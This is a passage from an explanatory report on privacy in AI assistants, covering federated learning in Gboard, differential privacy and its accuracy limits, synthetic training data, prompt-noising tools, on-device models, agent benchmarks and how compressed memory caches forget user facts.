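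To find the word order, the researchers had the updated model write sentences using only the recovered words, starting from each in turn. They kept the sentences to which the updated model gave a much higher probability than the original model did. With long enough training on the phone, the reconstructions came close to the original sentences. Mixing as many as 256 sentences into one update gave little protection. Noise added on the phone protected the text only when there was enough to make the model useless. Names, slang and other words missing from the dictionary came out as "unknown", so the recovered text was partly redacted.

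Suliman and Leith, who did not intercept anybody's updates, consider a server that follows the protocol but inspects what one phone sends. Clipping wouldn't stop such a server, because multiplying every change by 5/8 leaves the signs the same. Nor would the noise of DP-FTRL, which is added after the server receives the update. The timer only limits how often the server can inspect a phone's updates. The remaining measure is secure aggregation, which hides the individual update in a sum of thousands, but in 2023 Google used it for only two of the language models that Xu and colleagues report.

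Where it wasn't in use, users depended on Google's internal rules. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023) says that a separate team runs the training service, which combines updates immediately, doesn't log individual ones and gives no engineer access to them. The paper adds that the service discards IP addresses before combining updates and receives no device-specific identifier. This partly addresses another concern of Suliman and Leith, who point out that most Google telemetry carries an Android ID that can be traced to a person's account. But phone owners had no way to check these claims.

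Suliman and Leith also doubt secure aggregation. Phones need some authority to confirm that the other participants are real, and here that authority is Google. A dishonest operator could group one real phone with fake ones, subtract the fake phones' known updates from the total, and be left with the real phone's update. According to Google's own white paper, the protection requires a server that runs the protocol correctly and enough honest participants. Secure aggregation is therefore a real barrier to a curious employee or a thief, but a weaker one to a company that is determined to cheat or is under a secret order to do so.

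### Text that nobody wrote

*Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) reports that by July 2025, all the Gboard production models trained on user data used federated learning with differential privacy. Model size had become the bigger obstacle, because systems like Google's can reliably train only about 10 million parameters on phones, while Gboard's proofreading feature uses a model with billions.

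One way round this is to have a large model write imitation phone messages on the company's servers and train on those. Xu and Zhang describe prompts such as "Imagine you are a user messaging family on a mobile phone." A small Gboard model pretrained on these messages had 22.8% higher next-word accuracy, in relative terms, than one pretrained on web pages, and no user's text was involved. Training on real typing afterwards still improved the models significantly, so the imitation messages did not fully replace it.

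Synthetic text based on real text is not automatically private. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the opposite belief as a common and dangerous misconception, because a generator can memorize and reproduce its training data. Differential privacy therefore has to cover whatever the generator learns from users.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing and Adapting Error Correction Data for Mobile Large Language Model Applications*, did this for proofreading with two small models of about 8 million parameters. One was trained only on public text, and the other was then trained further on users' phones, with an ε below 10. If the second model rates a sentence as much more likely than the first does, the sentence probably resembles what people type on phones. They used these scores, along with results from earlier live tests, to decide which synthetic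 examples to keep. In a live test, the resulting proofreader did 2.47% to 7.18% better on measures such as how often users accepted a correction. Some of that gain must come from having far more training examples, and the test doesn't separate that effect from the effect of choosing better ones.

*POPri*, a method from a group based mainly at Carnegie Mellon University, has phones score the synthetic text directly. *Private Federated Learning using Preference-Optimized Synthetic Data* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts with a language model on the server that writes ten samples for each of 1,800 prompts. The server converts the samples to embeddings and sends these to the phones. Each phone measures each sample's similarity to its user's text, clips the list of scores and adds noise, and secure aggregation combines the lists. For each prompt, the server then trains the language model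 to write more like the best-scoring sample and less like the fifth-best. After several rounds, the language model produces a large body of text, and the server trains the small phone model on it.

Hou and colleagues tested this on summaries of biology papers, treating each summary as one person's private data. The phone model predicted the next word correctly 60.6% of the time without training on the private data and 72.2% after training on it without privacy protection. At ε = 1, DP-FTRL reached 61.8% and POPri 68.6%. POPri thus closed up to 68% of the gap, against 10% for federated learning with differential privacy. On parliamentary speeches, it closed a little under half. POPri's accuracy was still 3.6 points below that of unprotected training on the summaries and 3.2 points below on the speeches.

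The 10% seems hard to reconcile with Gboard, where the same family of methods came with almost no loss, but the tests differ in several ways. Hou and colleagues simulated about 57,000 participants for the biology summaries, while Google has millions of users. Their phone model had 82 million parameters, far more than phones can reliably train in practice. Noise doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because DP-FTRL did no better at ε = 7 than at ε = 1, even though ε = 7 requires less noise. The result shows that synthetic data can help when there are few participants or the model is large. The evidence from live use still supports training directly on phones when the model is tiny and the number of users is huge.

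POPri also shifts work from the phones to the server. In one setting with 1,000 phones per round, ordinary federated learning made each phone download and upload 82 million numbers. With POPri, each phone downloaded about 7 million and uploaded 18,000, but the server needed nearly four hours of graphics processor time per round. The phones can only choose among the samples they receive. Hou and colleagues give the example of a user who types only Spanish when the model writes only English. That user's phone still has to score the samples, and may push the model towards something useless to the user.

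In *Synthesizing Privacy-Preserving Text Data via Finetuning without Finetuning Billion-Scale LLMs*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2025) use differential privacy to train a fairly small text generator, with 140 million parameters, on the private text itself. They then train another model on the generator's output. On medical abstracts at ε = 1, that model predicted 36.7% of words correctly. A model trained directly on the abstracts predicted 30.4% correctly with the same privacy guarantee and 46.0% without one. The generator is still too large to train on phones, so the method needs the text to be collected in one place.

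### Asking devices what is popular

Apple explained in 2025 how it polls devices to improve its own AI features. The simpler method is for Genmoji, which draws an emoji from a typed description. Apple asks randomly chosen devices whether they have seen a certain fragment of a description, and each device sometimes answers at random instead of truthfully, like the students with the coin in the exam survey. Apple sets the share of random answers so that it can discover a term only if hundreds of people use it. The answers carry no IP address or link to an Apple account.

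Emails are too long and varied for this, so Apple uses synthetic messages. A language model writes many of these on different subjects, such as "Would you like to play tennis tomorrow at 11:30AM?", without access to any real mail. Apple sends embeddings of the messages to a small number of devices. Each device compares them with a few of its user's recent emails and reports which is closest, with noise added. Apple learns which messages are chosen most often across all devices. If the tennis message is chosen often, Apple can write variants about soccer for another round. It then uses the most frequently chosen messages to train or test features such as email summaries. Only users who have agreed to share device analytics take part. Apple doesn't state an ε for either method in its account, so an outsider can't say how strong the protection is.

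Google uses similar counting to keep Gboard's dictionaries current. *Improving Gboard language models via private federated analytics* (Sun and Sun, 2024) describes using differential privacy and secure server hardware to discover words that are not yet in its dictionaries.

### The 2026 system

In September 2026, Google described a new design in *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026). The design drops on-device training, which had seemed the defining feature of federated learning. Phones instead encrypt their training examples and upload them, and the training happens inside secure enclaves on Google's servers.

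A phone attaches to its upload a policy that lists the exact programs allowed to read the data. Before uploading, the phone checks that a public log contains both the policy and the software of the service that holds the keys. That service also runs in an enclave and releases a key only to the listed programs. Outsiders can read those programs and confirm that they add the promised noise before releasing any result. Users of the older system had to trust the server to do its part.

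The new arrangement also improves the privacy accounting. Because the server already has all the uploads, it doesn't have to wait for phones to be plugged in and can space out each phone's contributions as evenly as possible. For an English model at 5,000 rounds, the most times any phone took part fell from eight to three, and the smallest gap between a phone's contributions grew from 561 rounds to 1,822. To reach the same ρ, the new system needs a noise multiplier of 5.16, where the old one would have needed 9.54.

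The new system also reaches more people. In 38 days of training a Japanese model, the old system used data from 8.5 million of 35.5 million available phones. Most of the others were never selected or stopped partway. The new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used them all. In a live test of an English model with 3.5 million phones in each group, ρ fell from 0.641 to 0.215, which by the formula lowers ε from about 8.3 to 4.7. Typing speed and the rate of corrections stayed level, and training took three weeks instead of two months.

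Users' text now leaves their phones, but fewer parties can read it than when it stayed there and a server could inspect the updates. Suliman and Leith's attack would work only if someone broke into the enclave, which is possible in principle. Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025), in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, built the infrastructure earlier to sort transcripts from Google's Recorder app by topic, and they list its weaknesses. An operator might learn something from the length of the encrypted data, the timing of programs or the way they use memory. Nobody outside can verify that the service destroys its keys on schedule. The system also assumes that Google and the chip maker aren't working together. Daly and colleagues add that the operator can see which uploads go into each round, though not their contents. They have trained models of up to 10 million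 parameters this way, so the new system can't yet be used to train a chatbot.

### One model for everyone

All these methods produce one model shared by every user in a country or language. The model can learn that people who type "running" often type "late" next, but if it learned one user's school run, the protection would have failed, because clipping and noise are meant to keep any single phone from having a recognizable effect on the model. Adding noise to one user's data while keeping it useful to that user's own assistant is a different and harder problem.

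Gboard can work without a central record of what people type because a keyboard needs to know little about each user, and its models are small enough to run on the phone, where they can use the sentence in progress without sending it anywhere. Gboard's training method removes the need to collect users' text to train a personal agent, but it doesn't give the agent a memory of its user.

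## Differential privacy when the answer must fit one person

A personal agent's answer, unlike the output of Gboard's shared models, should depend as strongly as possible on one person's data. Differential privacy limits that dependence, so applying it to the answer itself limits how good the answer can be.

### How well a private answer can fit

Suppose an assistant recommends one of k restaurants, and its user has one favorite, equally likely to be any of them. The assistant can read the user's profile and choose by any method, as long as its answer is ε-private with respect to that profile. *Locally Differentially Private In-Context Learning* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) defines this guarantee for one person's data, where it is called local differential privacy. For any two possible inputs, a given output may be at most e^ε times as likely with one as with the other.

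Let p be the chance that the assistant picks the favorite, and assume that it is the same whichever restaurant that is. If the favorite is A, the assistant picks A with probability p. If the favorite were B instead, the definition requires the assistant to pick A with a probability of at least p/e^ε, since otherwise the answer "A" would give away too much about the profile. The same holds for each of the other k − 1 restaurants that a user who prefers B doesn't want. The chances of the right pick and all the wrong picks can't add up to more than 1, so

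p + (k − 1) · p/e^ε ≤ 1

and solving for p gives

p ≤ e^ε / (e^ε + k − 1)

If the assistant does better for some favorites than for others, averaging over all k of them gives the same limit for the average.

With two options and ε = 1, the assistant can be right at most 73% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. With 100 options, the limit falls to 2.7%, compared with 1% for a random guess. Raising ε to 5 increases that limit to 60%, but then an answer can be 148 times as likely under one profile as under another. To be right 90% of the time, the assistant needs an ε of at least 6.8 with 100 options and 11.4 with 10,000.

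No algorithm can beat this limit, and k-ary randomized response, the simple method Zheng and colleagues use, reaches it. The program reports the true value with probability e^ε/(e^ε + k − 1) and otherwise reports one of the k − 1 other values at random. The coin-flipping exam survey is the case where k = 2 and ε = ln 3, so each student gives the true answer with probability 75%.

Real preferences aren't equally likely, so an assistant could score higher by recommending whatever is most popular, but that isn't personalization. Asking again doesn't solve the problem, because ten separately randomized answers at ε = 1 have a total ε of 10. The accuracy limit for 100 options is then 99.6%, so the guarantee no longer prevents an observer from working out the user's favorite.

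### Joint differential privacy

The limit is so severe because it protects the profile from everyone who sees the answer, including the user, who already knows what is in it. Joint differential privacy leaves the user out of that group. Chien, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Private Alternating Least Squares*, explain that any information that passes between users must be differentially private, but each user's own output may draw on that user's data in full. The condition is

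P[A₋ᵢ(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[A₋ᵢ(D₋ᵢ) ∈ S] + δ

Here A is an algorithm that produces one output for each user, and D is everybody's data. D₋ᵢ is the same data without user i, and A₋ᵢ is the set of outputs for everyone except user i. The condition must also hold with the two sides exchanged, for every user and every set of results S. It differs from the ordinary definition only in ignoring user i's own output. Because A₋ᵢ includes all the other users' outputs, the limit holds even if those users pool their results to learn about user i.

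The usual way to meet this condition is the billboard model, which *Personalization Improves Privacy-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Federated Learning* (2022) describes. A server computes a differentially private summary of all users' data and publishes it to everyone. Each user then combines the summary with their own data to get a personal model.

Suppose Ana and Ben both use such a system. Ana's data can affect Ben's recommendations only through the published summary, which is ε-private with respect to her. Ben's phone can't weaken that guarantee by processing the summary, because further computation on a differentially private result can't reveal more about the people behind it. Ana's phone adds no noise to her own recommendations, so the restaurant limit doesn't apply to them. It still applies to anyone who tries to guess her favorite from the summary.

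Joint differential privacy limits what outputs reveal, not who holds the data. A company could keep every rating in readable form, run the whole calculation on its own servers and still satisfy the definition. In *Learning across Data Owners with Joint Differential Privacy* (2023), for example, the server runs the private algorithm on the owners' sensitive information and then broadcasts the result. To avoid a central record, the company would also have to keep the personal part of the calculation on the user's device and compute the shared part without collecting readable data, as Google now does for its keyboard. The guarantee also doesn't cover what Ana's recommendations reveal about her if she posts them online.

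### Films without a viewing history

In October 2006, Netflix offered a million dollars for a better recommendation algorithm. It published 100 million ratings by 480,189 subscribers, about an eighth of its customers, with their names removed. Netflix told contestants that even people who knew all their own ratings probably couldn't reliably find themselves in the data. *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008) showed that a stranger who knew a few facts about a subscriber could find that subscriber's ratings.

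Their algorithm starts from what an acquaintance might know, such as a few films someone rated, with approximate ratings and dates. It scores every record by how well it matches, giving more weight to films that few people rated because they narrow the search more. It accepts the best match only if its score is more than 1.5 standard deviations above the runner-up's. Otherwise it treats the person as absent from the data.

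The algorithm could single out 99% of the Netflix records from eight ratings, even if two were wrong and the dates were off by up to 14 days. Two ratings with dates accurate to three days were enough for 68%. For the other 32%, the searcher needed about 3 more bits of information, enough to choose among eight candidates, compared with 19 bits at the start. These figures come from simulations in which the researchers took the known facts from the records themselves. The researchers also used public IMDb ratings to identify the Netflix records of known users, and found signs of their political views.

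The attack works because the vast majority of subscribers have records unlike anyone else's in the data. Adding small random errors to the ratings would not stop the attack, which tolerates errors, and adding large ones would make the data useless for recommending films. An assistant's memory contains far more detail than a list of films, so removing the user's name from it would probably protect the user even less.

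In *Differentially Private Recommender Systems* (2009), Mironov and McSherry adapted the Netflix contest's leading algorithms to differential privacy and applied them to the contest data. The privacy limit applies to the recommender's calculation, so nobody has to publish individual records. But in a later test on MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, one of their methods was less accurate than predicting the same average rating for every film, according to figures that Chien and colleagues took from an earlier paper. That method's error is also not guaranteed to shrink to zero as the number of users grows.

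Chien and colleagues narrowed the gap by adding noise only where one user's data affects another's results. Their recommender represents each film and each user as a short list of numbers, with all lists the same length. It predicts a rating by multiplying the user's list and the film's list entry by entry and adding up the products. Training alternates between computing each user's list from that user's own ratings, with the film lists fixed, and computing each film's list from the ratings of everyone who rated it, with the user lists fixed.

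Only calculating the film lists combines different people's data. The algorithm therefore limits the length of each user's list, uses at most a set number of each person's ratings, usually 50 or 60, and adds noise to the totals for every film but not to the user lists. The film lists can then be public, while each user's list stays private. Training takes one to three rounds instead of the 15 used without privacy, which limits the privacy loss.

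The table shows results on two versions of MovieLens, one with about 70,000 users and 10,677 films and the other with about 137,000 users and 20,108 films. The error is the root-mean-square error on ratings of up to five stars. The hit rate is the share of a user's hidden films that appeared among 20 recommendations.

| Test | ε = 1 | ε = 5 | ε = 10 | ε = 20 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
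| Error in predicted stars (lower is better) | 0.940 | 0.873 | 0.853 | 0.837 | 0.785 |
| Hit rate (higher is better) | 31.2% | 33.3% | 33.7% | 34.4% | 36.0% |

On the rating test, the quality loss is 0.068 stars at ε = 10 and more than twice that at ε = 1. About 40% of the loss at ε = 10 comes from limiting each person's ratings, which raised the unprotected model's error from 0.785 to 0.812 even without noise.

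The hit rate fell by only 4.8 points at ε = 1, from a baseline of 36.0%, but that comparison favors the private model. The baseline is an earlier published score for the same type of recommender, and a more elaborate unprotected model had reached 41.4%. Chien and colleagues also set δ to 1/n on this test, though it should be far smaller, and did not count the privacy loss from tuning in ε.

The hit-rate test still shows how a personal part would work on a phone. Its roughly 10,000 test users had contributed nothing to training. For each user, the researchers calculated the user's list from some of their ratings and the film lists, without adding noise, and checked whether it predicted the remaining films. A phone could do the same with the film lists and its owner's ratings. If the recommendation also had to be private with respect to its own recipient, the chance of picking one favorite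 out of 20,108 equally likely films at ε = 1 would be at most about one in 7,400.

People with unusual tastes lose the most. The top 20% of films account for more than 85% of the ratings, and every film gets the same amount of noise, which drowns out the films with few ratings. At ε = 1, the best results on the rating test came from learning lists for only the most popular 5% of films and predicting the user's average rating for the rest. More users reduce the damage. With only 23% of the users, the new method was as accurate as the best earlier private method with all of them.

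### From film lists to language models

In a personal assistant, the language model would replace the film lists, and the user's memory would replace the user's list. Theorists have studied this arrangement for much simpler models. *Sample-Efficient Personalization* (2022) credits Jain and colleagues (2021), among others, with showing that the billboard approach allows significantly more accurate private methods.

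*Private Model Personalization Revisited* (2025) proves an upper limit on the error of a model that has one shared matrix and a short list of numbers for each user. Apart from the error that the best such model would make on the data, the limit has two main parts. The part due to privacy is proportional to 1/(nε), where n is the number of users. The other is proportional to 1/√m, where m is the number of examples from each user, and doesn't depend on ε. Going from a thousand users to a million makes the first part a thousand times smaller but leaves the second unchanged.

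A shared model also has to fit new users, whose data was not used to train it. *Privacy in Metalearning and Multitask Learning* (2024) proves that a private billboard method for a fixed group of users implies one that also works for newcomers. The system first produces a private representation, a shared way of describing the data. It then adapts this representation to the newcomer using their own data, with no privacy restriction on that step.

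A theorem about a matrix does not show how much a chatbot would lose under differential privacy. The evidence on language models covers the shared part and the personal part only separately. The Gboard models and the synthetic-data results of Hou and colleagues concern models that everyone shares. In the PersonaMem-v2 test, a small model did about as well with short notes on one user as with the full history, but that model had not been trained with differential privacy.

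Size is another obstacle. The lists for 20,108 films, with 32 numbers each, total about 640,000 numbers, which any phone can download. The strongest language models are far too large for that, so the user's memory has to be sent to the model, normally as readable text in the prompt. Joint differential privacy can't protect that text, because the provider reads it directly, without having to infer it from someone else's output.

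### Noise in the prompt

A device can add noise to the prompt before sending it. This is also local differential privacy, so the limit from the restaurant example applies to every detail the device randomizes. Hou and colleagues decided against having phones send noisy text even for training a shared model, because a server can't add up texts as it can numbers. It therefore can't use secure aggregation to hide one person in the sum, and each text needs more noise.

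In the setup of Zheng and colleagues, an organization puts many people's records into a prompt as examples and randomizes the sensitive label on each. Averaging over the examples helps the model learn the general pattern despite the noisy labels, though its accuracy falls as ε gets smaller. A prompt about one user's dentist appointment doesn't contain many people's records to average over.

*Whistledown* (McMurray and Tirmazi, 2025) describes a tool of the same name, made by the company Dorcha, that alters prompts on the user's device. The tool replaces names, places, dates and numbers, and keeps each replacement the same throughout a conversation so that it can restore the original names in the reply. In its more elaborate mode, it converts a name to an embedding of 128 numbers, adds noise to each number, and picks the name in its dictionary whose embedding is closest to the result. The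 scale of the noise is 2√128/ε, or about 23 at ε = 1 and 0.06 at ε = 400.

At ε = 1, a complaint about Ibrahim and Fatima became one about Cooper and Bell. At ε = 400, it became one about Yusuf and Medina, names that still suggest the original pair's ethnic background. The formal guarantee is practically meaningless at that setting, since e^400 has 174 digits.

Replacing a name often does no harm because the advice doesn't depend on it, but it can depend on places and numbers. In another of Whistledown's examples, a woman travels to Dallas with her husband and comes back alone, saying that he has a business emergency in Chicago, but the writer of the prompt has seen him in Miami. At ε = 1 the cities became Cairo, Amman and London, which changes what a model could say about how plausible her story is. Whistledown also adds noise to dates, and a dentist appointment shifted by a random number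 of days is useless to an agent that has to book it. The noise can also be too weak. In one example, the altered phone number kept the first six digits and was only 130 away from the real one.

McMurray and Tirmazi measured a delay of 1.2 to 1.4 seconds for a 59-word sentence on a laptop, but they did not measure the effect on the answers. They also concede that the rest of the text can identify people. If someone writes about a quarrel with a colleague over a missed deadline, a reader who knows the writer's employer may guess who the colleague is, whatever name the prompt uses. A few unaltered details in a prompt may be enough to single someone out, as a few film ratings were for Netflix subscribers.

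*PRISM* (Zhan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) measured how much its privacy protections damaged the answers. The system checks a prompt for names, places and similar details, and for signs that it is personal, so it treats "I plan to travel solo to Tokyo" differently from "Which country is Tokyo located in?" It sends harmless prompts to the cloud model unchanged and keeps the most sensitive ones on the device. For prompts in between, it uses randomized response to change both the category and the value of each sensitive detail. The cloud model writes an outline from the altered prompt, and a small local model, which has the original, turns the outline into an answer.

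The restaurant limit shows how much work this can leave for the local model. If the system chose among 100 cities with ε = 1, it would keep Tokyo 2.7% of the time. The rest of the time, the local model would have to turn an outline for another city, such as Lima, into a plan for Tokyo.

Zhan and colleagues put together 160 prompts about travel, medicine, banking and general knowledge, partly from existing datasets, and had GPT-4o grade the answers from 1 to 10.

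| Method | What the cloud model receives | Score | Quality loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud model only | The original prompt | 8.14 | – |
| PRISM | The original, an altered version or nothing | 6.88 | 1.26 |
| Noise on detected details | An altered version | 5.94 | 2.20 |
| Noise on every word | An altered version | 5.72 | 2.42 |
| Local model only | Nothing | 5.09 | 3.05 |

Adding noise to every word lowered quality so much that using the cloud model improved the score by only 0.63 points over not using it. PRISM closed about 59% of the gap between the local model and the cloud model. Some of that gain must come from harmless prompts that it sent unchanged. If the 40 general-knowledge prompts matched the cloud model's average, the other 120, which needed protection, averaged about 6.5, roughly 1.7 points below it. GPT-4o was both the main cloud model and the judge, so it may also have favored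 the unprotected answers.

PRISM's scores changed little with ε, so the noise may not be the main cause of its loss in quality. The choice of local model mattered more in at least one case. When paired with GPT-4o, the smallest local model, with 1.1 billion parameters, scored 5.28, while three slightly larger ones scored between 6.91 and 7.16.

PRISM's privacy guarantee covers each altered detail separately, so the ε values add up when a prompt contains several, and the rest of the text has no protection. The paper also says that giving names a larger share of ε for their category protects them more, but a larger ε means less noise. Under its formulas, a name is usually replaced by a random name, while a place is more likely to be replaced by something that isn't a place.

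## Running the whole assistant on the user's own device

If the model runs on the device that holds the user's files, prompts don't have to leave the device or be disguised with noise. The provider never receives them, so it can't read or keep them. But the user has to make do with a smaller model, and how much worse it performs depends on the device and the request.

Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) reported the most hopeful figure in *Intelligence per Watt*, where local models successfully answered 88.7% of a million queries. They tested more than 20 models that use at most 20 billion parameters for each token they write. Every query was single-turn, meaning one question and one answer. About half were prompts that people had typed into ChatGPT, and most of the rest were reasoning questions in fields such as mathematics, physics and chemistry. The study also measured speed and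 energy use on eight kinds of AI chip, from a Mac's to those in data centers.

### What the 88.7% counts

The local model succeeded on a reasoning question if its answer matched the known correct one. A request for a poem has no correct answer, so GPT-4o judged replies to the ChatGPT prompts by comparing the local model's reply with one from Qwen3-235B, a much larger model. A win or a tie for the local model counted as success.

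A query also counted as answered if any of the 20-odd models succeeded, but a user at home can't know in advance which one will. The best single model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, succeeded on 71.4% of queries. Qwen3-4B, which is small enough for a phone, succeeded on 49.6%. Pooling inflates the score most on multiple-choice questions. If twenty models guessed independently on a question with ten options, at least one would be right 88% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰). The real models did much better than guess, but a user who ran all of them could still gain at most the 17 points between the best model and the pool.

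The chat standard is lenient too. Judged in the same way, GPT-5 won or tied 81.9% of the time and GPT-OSS-120B 89.2%, although GPT-5 was far ahead on the reasoning questions, with 82.9% against 65.0%. The chat score therefore probably depends on the judge's taste in style as well as on how useful the answers were.

Success varied more with the type of question than with its subject. In a breakdown by occupation, at least one local model succeeded on 98.4% of chat prompts but only 63.0% of reasoning questions. Elsewhere the study reports 88.3% for reasoning questions, apparently with a larger pool of models. For architecture and engineering, the rates were 98.9% for chat and 40.8% for reasoning. Among chat prompts, success was lowest for office and administrative support (91.6%), the category closest to a personal assistant's work.

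Local models have improved quickly. The best of 2023 succeeded on 23.2% of queries and the best of 2024 on 48.7%. But the devices that run them vary widely. GPT-OSS-120B uses fewer than 20 billion parameters at a time but has to keep all 120 billion in memory, which needs something like a Mac with 128 GB. An iPhone 16 Pro has 8 GB. On that phone, Qwen3-4B, compressed to 4 bits per parameter, answered 38.0% of a sample of queries successfully and took 37 seconds per query. On the Mac, the same compressed model scored 44.5% and took 3.5 seconds.

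### From answering to acting

An agent builds each step on the last, so an early mistake can ruin the whole task, whereas a wrong answer in a chat means one bad reply. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time and can't recover from errors, it completes a 20-step task 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it completes the task 82% of the time. Real agents notice and repair some of their mistakes, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests why a modest gap between models on single questions can become a large one on tasks with many steps.

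Radovič, Canini and Pejović (2026), in *Should SLMs Be in the Driver's Seat?*, measured how model size affects performance on AppWorld, a test in which an agent carries out a user's requests in nine simulated apps. The model issues a command, reads the result and chooses the next command until it has finished. The table gives results on the easier of the test's two sets of tasks. The middle column shows each model's size in memory at 4 bits per parameter.

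| Model | Memory for the model alone | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Under 2 billion parameters | Under 1 GB | 0% |
| 2–5 billion parameters | 1–2.5 GB | At most 5.9% |
| Qwen 3.5, 9 billion | 4.5 GB | 45% |
| Gemma 4, 12 billion | 6 GB | 73% |
| Qwen 3.6, 27 billion | 13.5 GB | 81% |

Models of about 4 billion parameters can thus answer half of the single questions but complete almost none of the agent tasks. The models that do well as agents are too big for most phones, which also need memory for the operating system and other apps. However, an older Qwen model with 122 billion parameters completed 57% of the agent tasks, well below the newer one with 27 billion, so better training may make phone-sized models useful agents.

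*MyPCBench* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test and closer to a personal agent's work. It simulates the computer of Michael Scott, the office manager in the sitcom *The Office*, with 17 web apps that contain 2,398 emails, 1,812 bank transactions, 679 calendar events and other data. Its 184 tasks are based on requests that OpenClaw users made to their agents. In one, Michael wants to know what he usually tips on food deliveries, and in another, whether his credit card can cover both trips he has booked.

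Claude Opus 4.6, running in the cloud, fully completed 55.4% of the tasks. The 35-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5 completed 7.6%, and the 9-billion-parameter version completed 2.7%. The larger Qwen met 42.5% of the individual requirements, so it often did part of the job. On tasks that involved seven or more apps, Opus completed 36% and neither Qwen completed any. The agents worked mostly from screenshots, and the smaller Qwen took an average of 69 steps per task. It did much worse here than on AppWorld, where commands and results are text, and having to find the right button on a screen may be much of the reason. These models date from the first half of 2026, and both cloud and on-device models have improved since.

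A powerful home computer narrows the gap. In *AgBench*, Han and Saikumar (2026) compared a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, running on a PC with a top-end graphics card, with DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cloud model, on 60 tasks that included analyzing files, finding information and repairing software. The local model completed 35 tasks and the cloud model 50, a difference of 25 percentage points, though repeated runs of the same setup differed by up to six tasks. The gap was widest in complex command-line work, where the local model completed 4 of 12 tasks and the cloud model 11. Both completed 5 of 8 calculation tasks. DeepSeek V4 Flash is not the strongest cloud model, so the gap between the local model and the best cloud model is probably larger.

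The local agent was also slower. On tasks that every setup completed, it took 7.0 minutes on average, compared with 2.1 for the cloud agent. On a compact computer with a weaker graphics chip, it took 15 minutes. Running eight tasks at once cut its successes from 35 to 12, mainly because the tasks exhausted their shared memory. The cloud agent still completed 48. A personal agent that has to answer messages while it books a trip would run into the same limit.

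In return for these losses, the user gets more privacy. Han and Saikumar identified 527 sensitive items in the task files, such as credentials and personal records. The cloud agent's provider received 76% of them, but no cloud model received any when the agent ran locally. An agent can also do most of the work on the device and use a cloud model for help, which recovers some quality but gives up some privacy.

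### Two different gaps

Reports that open-weight models, which anybody can download and run, have nearly caught up with closed ones concern a different gap. Epoch AI, a research group, calculates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the best closed models. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4–6 months on tests with public questions and 8–10 months on tests with secret ones. Developers can train on public questions, on purpose or by accident, so the longer lag may be more accurate.

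Either figure is small, but it applies only to people who can run the largest open models. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Tunguz (2026). At 4 bits each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, 175 times the memory of an 8 GB phone. A hospital or a company could run such a model on its own servers and keep its data away from any AI provider. Someone with only a phone has to choose between the cloud model and one with about 4 billion parameters, and the cloud model can do most agent tasks while the smaller one can do almost none.

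### A conversation that outgrows the model

Even a model that fits leaves little room for what the user has told it. When a language model reads a token, it computes two lists of numbers for it in every layer, a key and a value, and it consults these lists whenever it writes a later token. Software saves them in a key-value cache so that the model doesn't have to reread the whole conversation before each reply. For Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, every token of conversation adds

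28 layers × 2 lists × 512 numbers × 2 bytes = 57,344 bytes

A session of 32,000 tokens therefore needs about 1.9 GB. *Will My Assistant Remember My Allergy?* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a user produces about 100,000 tokens in a month. By then the cache takes 5.7 GB and the compressed model takes 3.8 GB, which together exceed the memory of an iPhone 16 Pro.

A month of conversation is about 400 KB of plain text, less than most photos, so a phone could store years of it. But the model has to reread the text for every new question, which takes time and drains the battery. Radovič and colleagues point out that small models also become less accurate as the text gets longer. Developers therefore often compress the cache instead, discarding the parts that seem least important.

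Zhu and colleagues asked what such an assistant forgets. If a user mentions on Monday that penicillin gives them a rash and asks on Friday what to take for a sinus infection, a real assistant has to decide on Monday whether to keep that fact. Earlier tests of compression gave the software the whole conversation with the final question already in it, so it could keep the facts needed for the answer.

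To test this, the researchers wrote 100 conversations of 30 rounds each. Most rounds are everyday requests about reminders, shopping lists or the weather. In the 3rd and 16th rounds, the user mentions something important in passing, such as an allergy, a medication or an emergency contact, and at the end of the conversation asks a question that depends on it. The software kept 20% of the cache. The table shows how often the assistant recalled the fact when the software compressed the cache with the question available and when it did so before the question was asked.

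| What the software kept | Question visible | Question hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 96% | 97% |
| The parts that matter most to the latest stretch of text (SnapKV) | 83% | 1% |
| The parts that matter most to a single position at the end | 87% | 0% |
| The parts the model has used most over the whole conversation (H2O) | 8.5% | 0% |

This is mostly because the software can choose only about 7 of the blocks it keeps. A conversation fills about 161 blocks of cache, and 20% of that is 32, but about 25 of those automatically go to the very beginning of the conversation and the most recent text. H2O, the best of the methods at spotting the fact, ranked the blocks containing it between 16th and 59th, too low to be kept. It recalled the fact 43% of the time with 40% of the cache and 96.5% of the time with 80%, but keeping 80% saves hardly any memory.

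Keeping a separate list of facts worked better. The researchers asked the same model to write down anything of lasting importance, then gave it that list along with the final question. It recalled the fact 51% of the time, and the facts it missed were ones it had left off the list. The researchers used a single prompt and did not refine it, so a better prompt could probably improve recall, as could a model trained to take notes, like the one in the PersonaMem-v2 test.

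The failures were at least safe ones, since the assistant asked the user to repeat the information in 196 of 198 cases and never made up a different drug or contact. Other models may fail differently, and real people mention their allergies in messier ways than these templates do. The results also cover only methods that need no extra training. Compression can't be relied on to delete a fact either, because the software kept 86% of the fact's blocks when it could see the question.

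### Choosing what to keep

*From Volume to Value* (Lee, Kim and Gong, 2026) takes the idea of a separate store further. Its system, EPIC, starts from a list of the user's preferences and keeps only material relevant to at least one of them.

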